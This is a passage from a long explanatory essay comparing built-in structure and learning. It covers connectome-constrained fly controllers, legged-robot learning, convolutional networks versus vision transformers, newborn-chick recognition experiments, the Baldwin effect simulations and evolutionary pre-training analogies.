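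The difference came from a pattern Sherrington described over a century ago, in which a pathway that excites one muscle also inhibits its opponent. Both real networks had this pattern, and none of the rewired ones did. When the team swapped inputs between the two opposing groups of motor neurons, the groups became active together, whereas swapping inputs within a group preserved at least 81% of the alternation score. The result was clearer in one fly than in the other, and even the better score was far from perfect alternation, so the wiring alone does not produce a full walking pattern in this model.

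Training changes the comparison because it can compensate for wiring. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a fly's brain connectome as the fixed core of a controller for a simulated fly. Trained layers carried signals in from the senses and out to the joints. The controller first learned to imitate a conventional network that could already walk and fly, then improved through reinforcement learning. The table gives the average error in the body's direction, in degrees, at a target speed of 3 centimetres per second.

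| Core of the controller | Walking straight | Turning sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Rewired, same number of connections for each neuron | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 11.3 | 125.4 |
| Conventional network | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The network with the real wiring also learned faster during imitation, though it is hard to say why. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate connections as excitatory, whereas Pugliese and colleagues and Guan and colleagues treated them as inhibitory. The real wiring still did better when Jin and colleagues removed the connection strengths, so its advantage seems to depend on which neurons connect and not on the signs. The brain connectome also leaves out the nerve cord, where a fly's stepping rhythm arises, so the trained parts had to make up for its absence.

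Trained layers can make almost any wiring look suitable for controlling a body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint in which a network based on a roundworm's connectome controls the body of a simulated fly. The preprint appeared two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. If a network with a worm's wiring can make a simulated fly walk, a video of walking is poor evidence that a model has captured the fly's own circuit.

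Shuffled wiring can even do better than an animal's real wiring. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals that searched for food, starting from either a simplified fly connectome or shuffled versions of it, and the shuffled versions scored higher by the end. Standard shuffling had sent about 10.6% of the smell sensors' output directly to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the fly, and these direct connections were useful in a simple world. When Park shuffled only the interior and left the sensory and motor connections alone, the difference almost vanished. Adding the same direct connections to the fly connectome raised its score in all ten repeats.

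How thoroughly the wiring is shuffled also matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) created one of its controls for a fly vision network by making 250,000 swaps among the network's 1.5 million connections. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the original wiring survived.

Together, these experiments support only the claim that many kinds of wiring readily produce rhythm, while the pairing of opposing muscles depends on the specific wiring. Whether real wiring gives a trained controller a better start depends on the task and on which features of that wiring the shuffled comparison preserves.

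### Learning to walk with little built in

Robots can also learn to walk without a circuit copied from an animal. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics processor. A conventional network learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about 20, and then worked on the real robot. Because it learned from every simulated copy, the network got far more practice than any animal could in the same time.

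In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1 robot without simulation. The robot, the same model that Bhattasali and colleagues used, learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. The conventional network that fell over in the 2024 comparison therefore failed because its training did not match the robot, not because such networks cannot control one.

A network with little built-in structure can still be trained using prior knowledge. Bhattasali and colleagues note that engineers commonly put it into the reward, a sequence of increasingly difficult terrains, or recordings for the network to imitate. Rudin and colleagues used the first two. A reward that penalises jerky movement is a kind of inherited preference, though it acts only during training and gives an untrained network no ability to walk.

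These results weaken the argument that a machine needs an animal's circuit to learn walking quickly. A copied circuit still gives a better first attempt, needs far fewer parameters and produces more predictable gaits. The better first attempt matters most when early falls are dangerous, as they are for a newborn calf but rarely for a simulated robot.

### An hour of tuning, and what the body contributes

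Ruppert and Badri-Spröwitz (2022), in *Learning Plastic Matching of Robot Dynamics in Closed-Loop Central Pattern Generators*, combined a built-in rhythm with learning on a real robot. Their dog-sized robot, Morti, has leg springs that act somewhat like tendons. A pattern generator in its computer drives the legs, and sensors in the feet detect contact with the ground. If a foot lands earlier or later than predicted, feedback immediately corrects the rhythm.

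Frequent corrections indicate that the generator's settings do not suit the legs. A learning program therefore adjusted the settings to reduce the corrections, using the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for the next. Morti learned to walk within an hour. It also became 42% more energy-efficient, although the program was not designed to save energy, because a rhythm that suits the springs wastes less of it.

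Morti improved over a similar timescale to a piglet, whose speed relative to its size levels off about two hours after birth. In both, the rhythm is present from the start and the leg movements improve. But Morti improved because a program measured its errors and changed its settings, while its body stayed the same. A piglet's body and nervous system also mature in its first hours. The robot shows that an hour of practice could be enough to fit a ready-made rhythm to a body, which is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of how piglets improve.

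Morti's savings also show that some of what looks like control comes from the legs. The engineer Tad McGeer described an extreme case in 1990, a two-legged "passive walker" that walks down a gentle slope with no motors or controller. Gravity and the swing of its legs produce the gait.

In an animal, muscles do part of this work, because a tensed muscle resists being stretched before any nerve signal can arrive. A simple formula for a joint of this kind is:

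torque = stiffness × (resting position − current position)

The nervous system can then set a resting position, and the joint returns to it after a bump. The quadruped controller similarly sends target positions to a lower-level program that pulls each joint towards them. In the simulated rat, Bhattasali and colleagues compared controllers that set the torque directly, the resting position alone, the resting position and stiffness separately, or the activity of two opposing muscles, which determines resting position and stiffness together. The choice substantially affected how well the controller trained and how well the rat walked, even though the spinal circuit was the same.

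The body also supplies information. According to The Transmitter, headless flies can walk on a slippery surface, and even make stepping movements in the air, when researchers stimulate certain descending neurons with light. With some of those neurons, though, the flies need sensation from their legs to coordinate all six and to slow down.

### Loading the dishwasher

In 2019 Zador wrote that no one could build a machine capable of building a nest, stalking prey or loading a dishwasher. But in September 2025 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. The robot was controlled by Helix, a network that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. Figure said that the same network had earlier folded towels and sorted packages, and that it needed new data but no new algorithm to load the dishwasher. Zador's other two examples are a poorer measure of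 what robots can learn, because engineers have less reason to build a machine that makes nests or hunts.

Loading the dishwasher still required demonstrations of that task. More general policies reduce the need for training in each new place. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a policy trained on robot recordings, images and text. Robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

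Like a precocial newborn, such a robot can act in surroundings it has never encountered. Its ability comes from weights trained on other robots' experience, not from a circuit copied from an animal. Its designers gave it a general-purpose architecture, and it learns almost everything about kitchens from data.

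## When built-in structure helps and when training data replaces it

Household robots of this kind learn from data much of what designers build into animal-like circuits. Researchers have compared the two approaches most thoroughly in image recognition, where they can vary the network and the number of training images while keeping the task the same.

### What a convolution assumes about images

A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, three per pixel. Suppose the first layer of a network has 16 units at every pixel position, or 65,536 in all. In a *fully connected* layer, every unit receives every number in the picture and has a threshold of its own:

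65,536 × (12,288 + 1) = 805,371,904 parameters

Now let each unit see only the 3 × 3 square of pixels around its own position. It needs 27 weights and a threshold:

65,536 × (27 + 1) = 1,835,008 parameters

A *convolutional* layer goes one step further and gives the same 28 numbers, called a filter, to all the units of one kind, wherever they are in the picture:

16 × (27 + 1) = 448 parameters

The convolutional layer has about 1.8 million times fewer parameters than the fully connected one, and each saving depends on an assumption. Small squares are enough only if nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones, and sharing the weights makes sense only if a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting everywhere. When an object moves across the picture, the layer's response moves with it, a property called *translation equivariance*.

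A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, which limits it to a subset of the functions a fully connected layer could in principle learn. Without this sharing, a network has to learn what an edge looks like separately at each position. Sharing weights is less suitable when position matters, as in chest X-rays, which show the heart in roughly the same place every time.

A brain can't copy a weight from one synapse to another, but a wiring rule that applies at every position, as in the repeated circuit of the fly's optic lobe, has a similar effect.

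### Convolutional networks against transformers

The *transformer*, an architecture that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, assumes much less about images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and treated the patches like the words of a sentence. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, x, and adds a learned code for its position. It then multiplies x by three matrices of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Patches exchange information through *self-attention*:

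attention(i, j) = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

output for patch i = the sum over all j of attention(i, j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and softmax turns the scores for patch i into positive numbers that add up to 1. A final matrix W_O then transforms the output. From the first layer onwards, any patch can draw on any other, depending on the weights and the picture. At the start of training, the position codes hold no information about which patches are neighbours. Some weight sharing remains, because the same matrices process every patch.

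Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" after pre-training such networks on image collections of different sizes and comparing them with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. After pre-training on ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs, the ResNets did better, and the larger transformers did worse than the smaller ones. On random subsets of a private Google collection, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used about as much computation at 9 million images, but better at 90 million or more. With all 303 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, against 87.54% for the best ResNet, and took about a quarter as much computing time to pre-train.

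Later work moved the crossover point in both directions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' mid-sized transformer reached about 78% accuracy when trained only on ImageNet. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the same photographs and reached 83.1%. Their main change was to show it cropped, distorted and blended versions of each picture. This also supplies prior knowledge, since a person has to know that a cropped cat is still a cat, but it puts that knowledge in the data instead of the architecture.

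Convolutional networks also caught up with transformers on large datasets. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues used design details from transformers in a purely convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pre-trained convolutional networks on about four billion images. These matched transformers that had used similar amounts of computing, and the best reached 90.4%. In 2025 Meta trained DINOv3, a transformer with seven billion parameters, on 1.7 billion unlabelled images and used it to train smaller networks, some of them convolutional.

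The 2020 result therefore holds for small image collections, where convolution helps unless something else supplies the missing knowledge. With hundreds of millions of images, a transformer can do without convolution. Even so, convolution does not appear to hold a network back when data are plentiful. The 2020 comparison tested a new transformer design against an older convolutional one that nobody had yet modernised.

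### Moving the preference into the initial weights

A network can also start with a preference for nearby pixels and be free to lose it. *ConViT* (2021) describes a transformer that blends two kinds of attention:

attention(i, j) = (1 − g) × attention by content + g × attention by position

The content part is ordinary self-attention. The position part depends only on where patch j lies relative to patch i. At the start of training, each attention unit, or *head*, concentrates on one fixed offset, such as the patch immediately to the left. Nine heads that cover a 3 × 3 square together act like a 3 × 3 convolution. Each head has its own gate g, which training can lower until position no longer affects that head.

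This "soft" preference helped most when data were scarce. Trained on 5% of ImageNet, about 64,000 photographs, the network reached 47.8% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary transformer. Trained on all of ImageNet, it reached 81.4% and the ordinary transformer 79.9%.

The gate and the position term are still additions to the architecture. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, left the architecture alone and changed only the initial weights. They examined transformers that others had already trained on images, looked for regularities in the weights, and wrote these into new networks by formula:

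W_Q × W_Kᵀ ≈ I

W_V × W_O ≈ −I

I is the identity matrix, so multiplying a list of numbers by I leaves it unchanged. The score qᵢ · kⱼ equals xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ, so under the first rule it is roughly xᵢ · xⱼ, the similarity of the two patches. Each patch therefore starts by attending mostly to patches like itself. If neighbouring patches have similar position codes, as in a common design based on sine waves, these tend to be its neighbours. Under the second rule, the output is roughly minus the average of the patches it attends to. The network adds this output to xᵢ, so the result initially represents how the patch differs from its surroundings, much like the output of an edge-detecting filter.

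The method raised accuracy by over 5% on CIFAR-10 and over 4% on ImageNet, and sped up training. Like pre-training on noise, it makes the network easier to train but doesn't improve innate performance, because a network with these weights still classifies at chance before training.

Trockman and Kolter's method sets the starting values of millions of weights with a few constants and two rules, which makes it one of the closest machine parallels to a wiring rule. The rules came from networks that had learned from data, so an outer loop of earlier training discovered the prior, and Trockman and Kolter compressed it by hand. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) goes further by writing convolution itself into the starting weights, and reports accuracy comparable to that of convolutional networks on small datasets.

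The approach also works on data other than images. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) applies it to Mamba, a network that reads a sequence by updating a running memory instead of comparing every item with every other. Mamba was slow to learn to copy a sequence from ordinary starting weights, but with mimetic weights it learned quickly and outperformed self-attention. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends the method to the transformer layers that process each patch separately.

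### Chicks and networks in the same small world

Such comparisons use millions of photographs that no newborn sees. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University instead compares animals and networks that have had the same experience. Chicks suit this work because they can look after themselves from the first day, so the laboratory can rear each one alone and control everything it sees.

In the experiment that most of the later work builds on, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber with two display screens. The only object they saw that week was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks *imprint*: they become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it. In the second week, the screens showed this object and an unfamiliar one side by side, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks stayed closer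 to their own object in all 12 ranges, even when the new view of it differed more, pixel by pixel, from the familiar view than the unfamiliar object did.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, put networks through the same experience:

1. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it walked around and moved its head.
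2. They trained networks from random weights on these images, without labels. One method has the network give similar internal descriptions to frames less than about 300 milliseconds apart, and different descriptions to other frames.
3. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart, using labelled pictures from 11 of the viewpoint ranges.
4. They tested the classifier on the twelfth range.

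The table shows results for convolutional networks, where guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 4-layer network learned from the timing of the frames, and the other two from artificially altered copies of single images. The deeper networks scored higher before training, as expected if each convolutional layer builds in a little more about images. Training then improved them less, and the deepest network didn't end up the best. Built-in structure and learning partly substituted for each other here. The "before training" scores still partly reflect training, because the classifier had learned from labels.

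In Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, the networks were mainly transformers, which learned by time alone from 80,000 images of the chamber. For frame t, the training program reduced:

loss = −log[(e^(s(t, t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t, t+2)/τ)) / the sum over all other frames k of e^(s(t, k)/τ)]

Here s is the similarity of two descriptions and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. The loss falls when a frame resembles the next two more than it resembles the rest. Transformers of every size matched or beat the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones. Convolutional networks that learned in the same way did 7.3% better. Pandey and colleagues think the built-in structure of these networks might explain the difference.

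### How much data a newborn gets

Pandey and colleagues question the common view that a newborn learns from very little data. If the brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second, a newborn takes in 36,000 an hour while awake. If it sleeps half the time, it takes in about 430,000 a day and 3 million in its first week. At this rate, 80,000 images would take a chick about four hours, including sleep. ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would take three days, and the 303 million in the Google collection nearly two years.

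The estimate is rough. The tenth of a second comes from a rhythm in the cortex, and consecutive images from one chamber are nearly identical, while ImageNet's photographs are almost all unrelated. The comparison also favours the networks, because the transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, more than the chicks had in their week.

The single-object chamber provides many views, and networks trained on it did about as well on the chicks' test as networks trained on video from cameras that people wore in daily life. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, looked into why. Their untrained transformers grouped unfamiliar objects by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a one-object chamber, they grouped them by shape, as chicks do. The preference for shape did not develop when the simulated chick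 could not move or look around freely.

Chicks and networks may also fail in similar ways. According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Wood's group later tested networks on the same problem and reported that transformers showed the same pattern of successes and failures.

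### Where the chicks do better

The classifier in these studies had labels for both objects, which the chicks did not have. To address this, the group trained a decoder, without labels, to reconstruct pictures of only the familiar object, then tested whether it reconstructed that object better than the unfamiliar one from new viewpoints. It did for the convolutional network and for three of the four transformers. But recognising an object from frozen features is still easier than acting on what one sees.

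*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) removed that advantage. Its 35 chicks spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background picture, and were then tested with new backgrounds. The artificial agents were networks in simulated chick bodies that chose their own movements. Over a million time steps, they were rewarded in proportion to how much of their view the object filled, and all of them learned to approach it.

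Every chick recognised its object on new backgrounds, but none of the agents did. In the basic version, when both objects appeared on the same kind of background, familiar or new, the agents chose at random. During rearing the object and its background had always appeared together, so a system that only learns which things appear together has no basis for separating them. The chicks may have separated them by motion, since the object turned and the background didn't, but that would require a tendency to treat things that move together as one thing. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Recognition* reports a similar gap between chicks and agents for new viewpoints.

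The most direct evidence for a built-in assumption about objects comes from Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They reared four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one of two screens always came out from behind the other, and four more in a world where it came out from behind the same screen. The object's movements were equally predictable in both worlds, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. In the tests the object stayed hidden, and all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen it had gone behind. A learner that simply fitted its experience would have gone to the other screen in the first world.

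Eight chicks is a small sample, though the researchers recorded many trials from each. A chick could also pass by going to where it last saw the object, without expecting objects to persist. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a screen moved in front of the object in the middle of the room and then carried it, hidden, to one side. Seven of eight chicks followed the screen, which makes this explanation less likely. Wood and colleagues call the expectation that objects persist a "core inductive bias", but do not say that experience is irrelevant. Chicks that watch objects jump about in plain view develop a poorer sense of object permanence.

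### Structure from waves

Wood and colleagues suggest that retinal waves could build in the bias before hatching, because a wave is a bounded thing that moves along a continuous path. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. They trained transformers on up to 160,000 frames of simulated retinal waves, using simulator settings for chicks and the same rule of matching frames close in time.

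Before this training, the transformers showed no organisation like that of a newborn's visual system. Afterwards, their early layers responded to the orientation of lines, their later layers grouped objects by shape, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the picture than units in earlier ones. A convolutional network has this last property by design. None of the three properties developed when the researchers shuffled the frames, so they depended on the order of the frames and not just on the individual images. Independent noise has no such order, so training on it could not have produced them.

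Pandey and colleagues infer that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, but their experiment doesn't support that much. In an animal, the waves come from a retina that grows under genetic instructions, and Pandey and colleagues also specified the learning rule and its 300-millisecond window in advance. The simulation shows that waves and a suitable rule are enough for a transformer, but zebrafish develop their sense of visual motion without nerve impulses, so at least one animal has another way. In a talk in March 2026, Samantha Wood placed the built-in structure in the body, describing general-purpose networks that develop such abilities when they are coupled to structured bodies.

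### The dispute over building things in

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for building innate machinery into AI. He disputed DeepMind's claim that its game-playing programs had learned from a blank slate, because their designers had given them both convolutional layers that suit a board and a method for searching through possible moves. He proposed ten things that a general intelligence might need from the start, including representations of objects, operations on variables, a notion of causality, the expectation that things persist along continuous paths, and translational invariance, the assumption behind convolution.

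Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, agreed in a 2017 debate with Marcus at New York University that some built-in structure is unavoidable, but he wanted as little as possible. He has often pointed out that infants take about nine months to be surprised when an unsupported object doesn't fall, which suggests to him that they learn even basic physics by watching. In a 2018 discussion with the linguist Christopher Manning, he called structure a "necessary evil" because any assumption is wrong for some of the data, and he guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years.

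The best-known argument against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. The essay describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech and vision, drawing on 70 years of work. Researchers built in what they knew, which helped at first but later held back progress, and general methods that could use more computing power then overtook their systems. Sutton attributes this ultimately to the falling cost of computing. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only methods that can discover ideas such as space, objects and symmetries, rather than simple versions of those ideas.

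A few days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that image recognition, the great success of the time, relied on convolution, which people had designed. He thought that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

The transformer results went against Brooks's prediction within two years. When trained on 303 million images, transformers needed a quarter to half as much computing as ResNets for the same performance. Brooks's point still holds in a weaker form, because a transformer applies the same weights to every image patch and so does not have to learn each pattern afresh at each position.

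The same results support the first half of Sutton's sequence, in which built-in knowledge helps early and loses its advantage as data and computing grow. They don't support the second half, in which that knowledge gets in the way, because modernised convolutional networks kept pace at four billion images. LeCun's guess has two years left to run, but convolutional networks are still in use. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. Such a study measures what researchers chose to work on, which is only indirect evidence that they were right.

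The evidence for Marcus's case varies across the items on his list. Building in translational invariance helps when data are scarce but is unnecessary when they are plentiful. The image comparisons provide almost no evidence about objects, causality or variables, because a network can name what is in a photograph without any of them. The chick experiments do address objects, and they support Marcus's case for animals, because a chick that has only ever seen hidden objects teleport still acts as if hidden objects don't teleport. They don't show whether a machine needs the same bias in advance or could get it from more varied experience.

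Sutton's argument also depends on computing and data that keep growing, and a newborn's do not. A chick must recognise its mother in its first days, so it cannot wait for another hundred million images. Researchers could follow up the failure of Garimella and colleagues' agents by giving such an agent a built-in tendency to group things that move together, then testing whether it recognises its object on a new background after the same million steps.

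## Evolution compared with the pre-training of large models

Wood's laboratory showed chicks and networks the same objects, but the chicks were the product of millions of years of evolution, while the networks started with random weights. A large language model, by contrast, starts a new task with weights pre-trained on trillions of words. Researchers disagree about whether pre-training corresponds to evolution, to an animal's own learning, or to neither.

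### What passes from one generation to the next

In a system with two loops, the outer loop chooses a starting point and the inner loop learns from it. The result depends on how the outer loop measures success and what it passes to the next generation. Gaier and Ha's search scored each network before it learned anything and passed on its wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues let each network learn first, then updated the genome based on what it had learned.

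An animal's number of offspring depends on what it can do at birth and on what it learns later, but its young inherit only DNA, which learning does not rewrite. Learning still affects which genes spread if it increases the number of offspring. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning that runs across generations, with the number of offspring as the reward.

### The Baldwin effect

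James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each proposed in 1896 that learned behaviour could gradually become innate in this way. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) gave the first convincing demonstration of the Baldwin effect, with a computer model.

"How Learning Can Guide Evolution" (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses an extreme case in which a network has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible arrangements. An animal with 19 connections right is no better off than one with none, so natural selection cannot favour arrangements that are close to the right one.

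Each simulated animal has one gene per connection. A gene with the value 1 sets its connection correctly from birth, and one with the value 0 sets it wrongly. The third value, "?", leaves the connection for the animal to set by learning.

1. Create 1,000 animals. Each gene has a 50% chance of being "?" and a 25% chance each of being 1 or 0.
2. Give every animal 1,000 attempts. On each attempt it sets all its switches at random, and if it finds the correct arrangement it keeps it and stops guessing.
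3. Choose parents at random, favouring those with higher fitness. Each child gets the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. A "?" passes on as a "?", however the parent ended up setting that switch.
4. Replace the old generation with the children and return to step 2.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the formula for fitness:

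fitness = 1 + (L − 1) × (1 − g/G)

Here L is the number of connections (20), G is the maximum number of guesses (1,000) and g is the guess on which the animal succeeds. An animal that succeeds on guess 500 has a fitness of 10.5, so it is 10.5 times as likely to become a parent as one that never succeeds, whose fitness is 1. An animal born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20.

The formula rewards partly correct genes. In the first generation, the chance that an animal has no 0 among its genes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so around three of the 1,000 animals can succeed. Such an animal has an 11% chance of finding the answer in 1,000 guesses if it has 13 switches to set, and a 62% chance if it has ten. Each additional correct gene therefore improves an animal's chances, whereas without learning only the twentieth would.

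In the simulation in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the incorrect gene, 0, disappears after about 20 generations, or about 20,000 animals. The remaining genes settle at about 55% correct and 45% "?", which leaves the connection to be set by learning. Hinton and Nowlan never found the solution when they ran the search without learning. Even if a perfect animal had appeared, mating with an ordinary partner would probably have broken up its combination of genes. With learning, a perfect animal's children can fill in the few connections they did not inherit.

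#### Whether the skill becomes innate

When this simulation settles, almost half the genes still depend on learning. Fontanari and Santos argue that such runs show only that selection favours the ability to learn. For the skill to become innate, the "?" genes must disappear too. They therefore repeated the simulation between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting, and followed each run until the whole population was genetically identical or a wrong or undecided gene had taken over at some position. Such a takeover is permanent because the model has no mutation.

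With learning, the fully correct set of genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. Without learning, the estimated chance was about one in ten million, extrapolated from easier cases. Learning can therefore make a skill far more likely to become fully innate, but in this model the skill usually becomes only partly innate.

This is because the advantage of being born with the skill shrinks as learning gets faster. An animal with five switches needs 32 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4 against the maximum of 20, so selection barely favours being born with the skill. Fontanari and Santos found that the skill was most likely to become innate when animals had around 250 guesses rather than 1,000, because each guess then lowers fitness more.

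This suggests one reason some newborns are more capable than others. A wildebeest calf that took a day to learn to stand would probably die, whereas a kitten can develop slowly because its mother cares for it. A piglet that finishes adjusting its gait within hours resembles an animal with a few switches left to set. The model does not test this, but it predicts that evolution will leave to learning whatever an animal can learn quickly and safely.

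The effect also requires an animal that can recognise success. Hinton and Nowlan point out that learning cannot help the animal otherwise, so this ability has to evolve first. They add that the effect is of little interest if evolution can reach a skill by small, useful steps. Walking is probably such a skill, since a clumsy walk is better than none. Fontanari and Santos doubt that structures which are useless until complete exist in nature at all.

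Cooperation, like learning, can let selection favour an incomplete set of genes. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by letting a group of four animals succeed if each correct gene was present in at least one of them. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then much more slowly towards 20. When each animal has 16 correct genes, a group already succeeds 97% of the time, so selection weakens near the end here too.

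### Networks bred to learn

Hinton and Nowlan's animals learn by guessing at random. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, replaced the guessing with ordinary network training. Their method, *evolutionary conditioning*, keeps the strict rule that children inherit nothing their parents learned:

1. Start with a population of networks with random weights.
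2. Train each one briefly on the task.
3. Score each network after this training.
4. Choose parents from the three best, and go back to the weights they had before training. Add a little random noise to these weights to make each child.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The first test of the method was balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a network earns one point for each time step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. Ordinary training and an ordinary evolutionary search both produced networks that scored 1,000. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, the networks averaged 5.28, no better than an untrained network's 6.88.

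The evolved networks still differed from untrained ones. Midler and Vazquez presented 10,000 random situations to each network and compared how hard the networks pushed the cart. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the evolved network's pushes were 0.04 away from those of the successful network from the ordinary evolutionary search and 0.41 away from those of the untrained network. Midler and Vazquez call this latent learning, though the evolved network did not keep the pole up.

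Midler and Vazquez tested how quickly the networks learned a second task, on the properties of plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, the correct output is "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The networks' error on this task did not fall during 4,000 generations of conditioning. But when they then trained the evolved networks in the ordinary way, the networks reached more than 99% accuracy after 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history.

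Here, inheritance sped up learning but did not improve a network's first attempt. Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse for inherited weights on their image task. The results differ because Midler and Vazquez scored networks only after training, so competence at birth did not raise a network's score. Their networks are closer to altricial young than to a zebra foal, which has to perform in its first hour.

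The faster learning also took a lot of computation to produce. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 training passes for each network, the outer loop used about 40 million passes. It saved each later learner about 1,450 passes, so it would take some 28,000 learners to save as many passes as the outer loop used. Evolved improvements can benefit many more animals than that, but an engineer who wants one network would do better to train it directly.

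#### What the reviewers questioned

The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews in August 2026. In its assessment, the journal called the study useful but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a control without evolutionary selection, to show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the best networks. The reviewer also thought it implausible for a genome to pass on a full set of weights, and noted that real evolution prepares animals for many tasks at once.

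The lack of a control matters because noise alone might explain part of the result. The networks for the second task started with weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Even without selection, 4,000 generations of noise would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.01 × √4,000, or 0.63. Larger starting weights alone can change how fast a network learns, and the shuffled weights of Shuvaev and colleagues sped up learning just by having a suitable range. Breeding from randomly chosen parents, with the same noise, would test this.

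The second reviewer suspected that the evolved weights simply give every item a distinct representation from the start, which would speed up learning without reflecting anything about how the categories are related. Ordinary networks learn this task in stages, separating plants from animals before birds from fish, but the evolved networks separated all the categories at once.

The second reviewer also doubted that the method is new. It closely resembles *model-agnostic meta-learning*, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. That method looks for starting weights θ that give a low error L after a step of training:

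minimise L(θ − α × ∇L(θ))

∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step size. A 2020 variant already used an evolutionary search for the outer loop. Keesing and Stork had already combined evolved starting weights with learning in 1990, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, where they objected that Hinton and Nowlan had modelled random search rather than learning. The reviewer reads their results as showing that the benefit depends strongly on how much each network learns in its lifetime, which Midler and Vazquez did not vary.

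The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an outer loop can make networks learn faster without making them better at the start, but much weaker evidence that selection caused the faster learning.

### What researchers say pre-training is

The outer loops in these simulations are small enough to run on a laptop, as Midler and Vazquez did, but no one can rerun the evolution of an animal such as a zebra. Karpathy's case for pre-training begins from that difficulty. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) says that a newborn zebra would not "get very far at all" if it moved its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program does before training. A network with billions of random weights has the same problem. Engineers cannot use evolution to solve it, so they train the network on a vast number of internet documents, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution".

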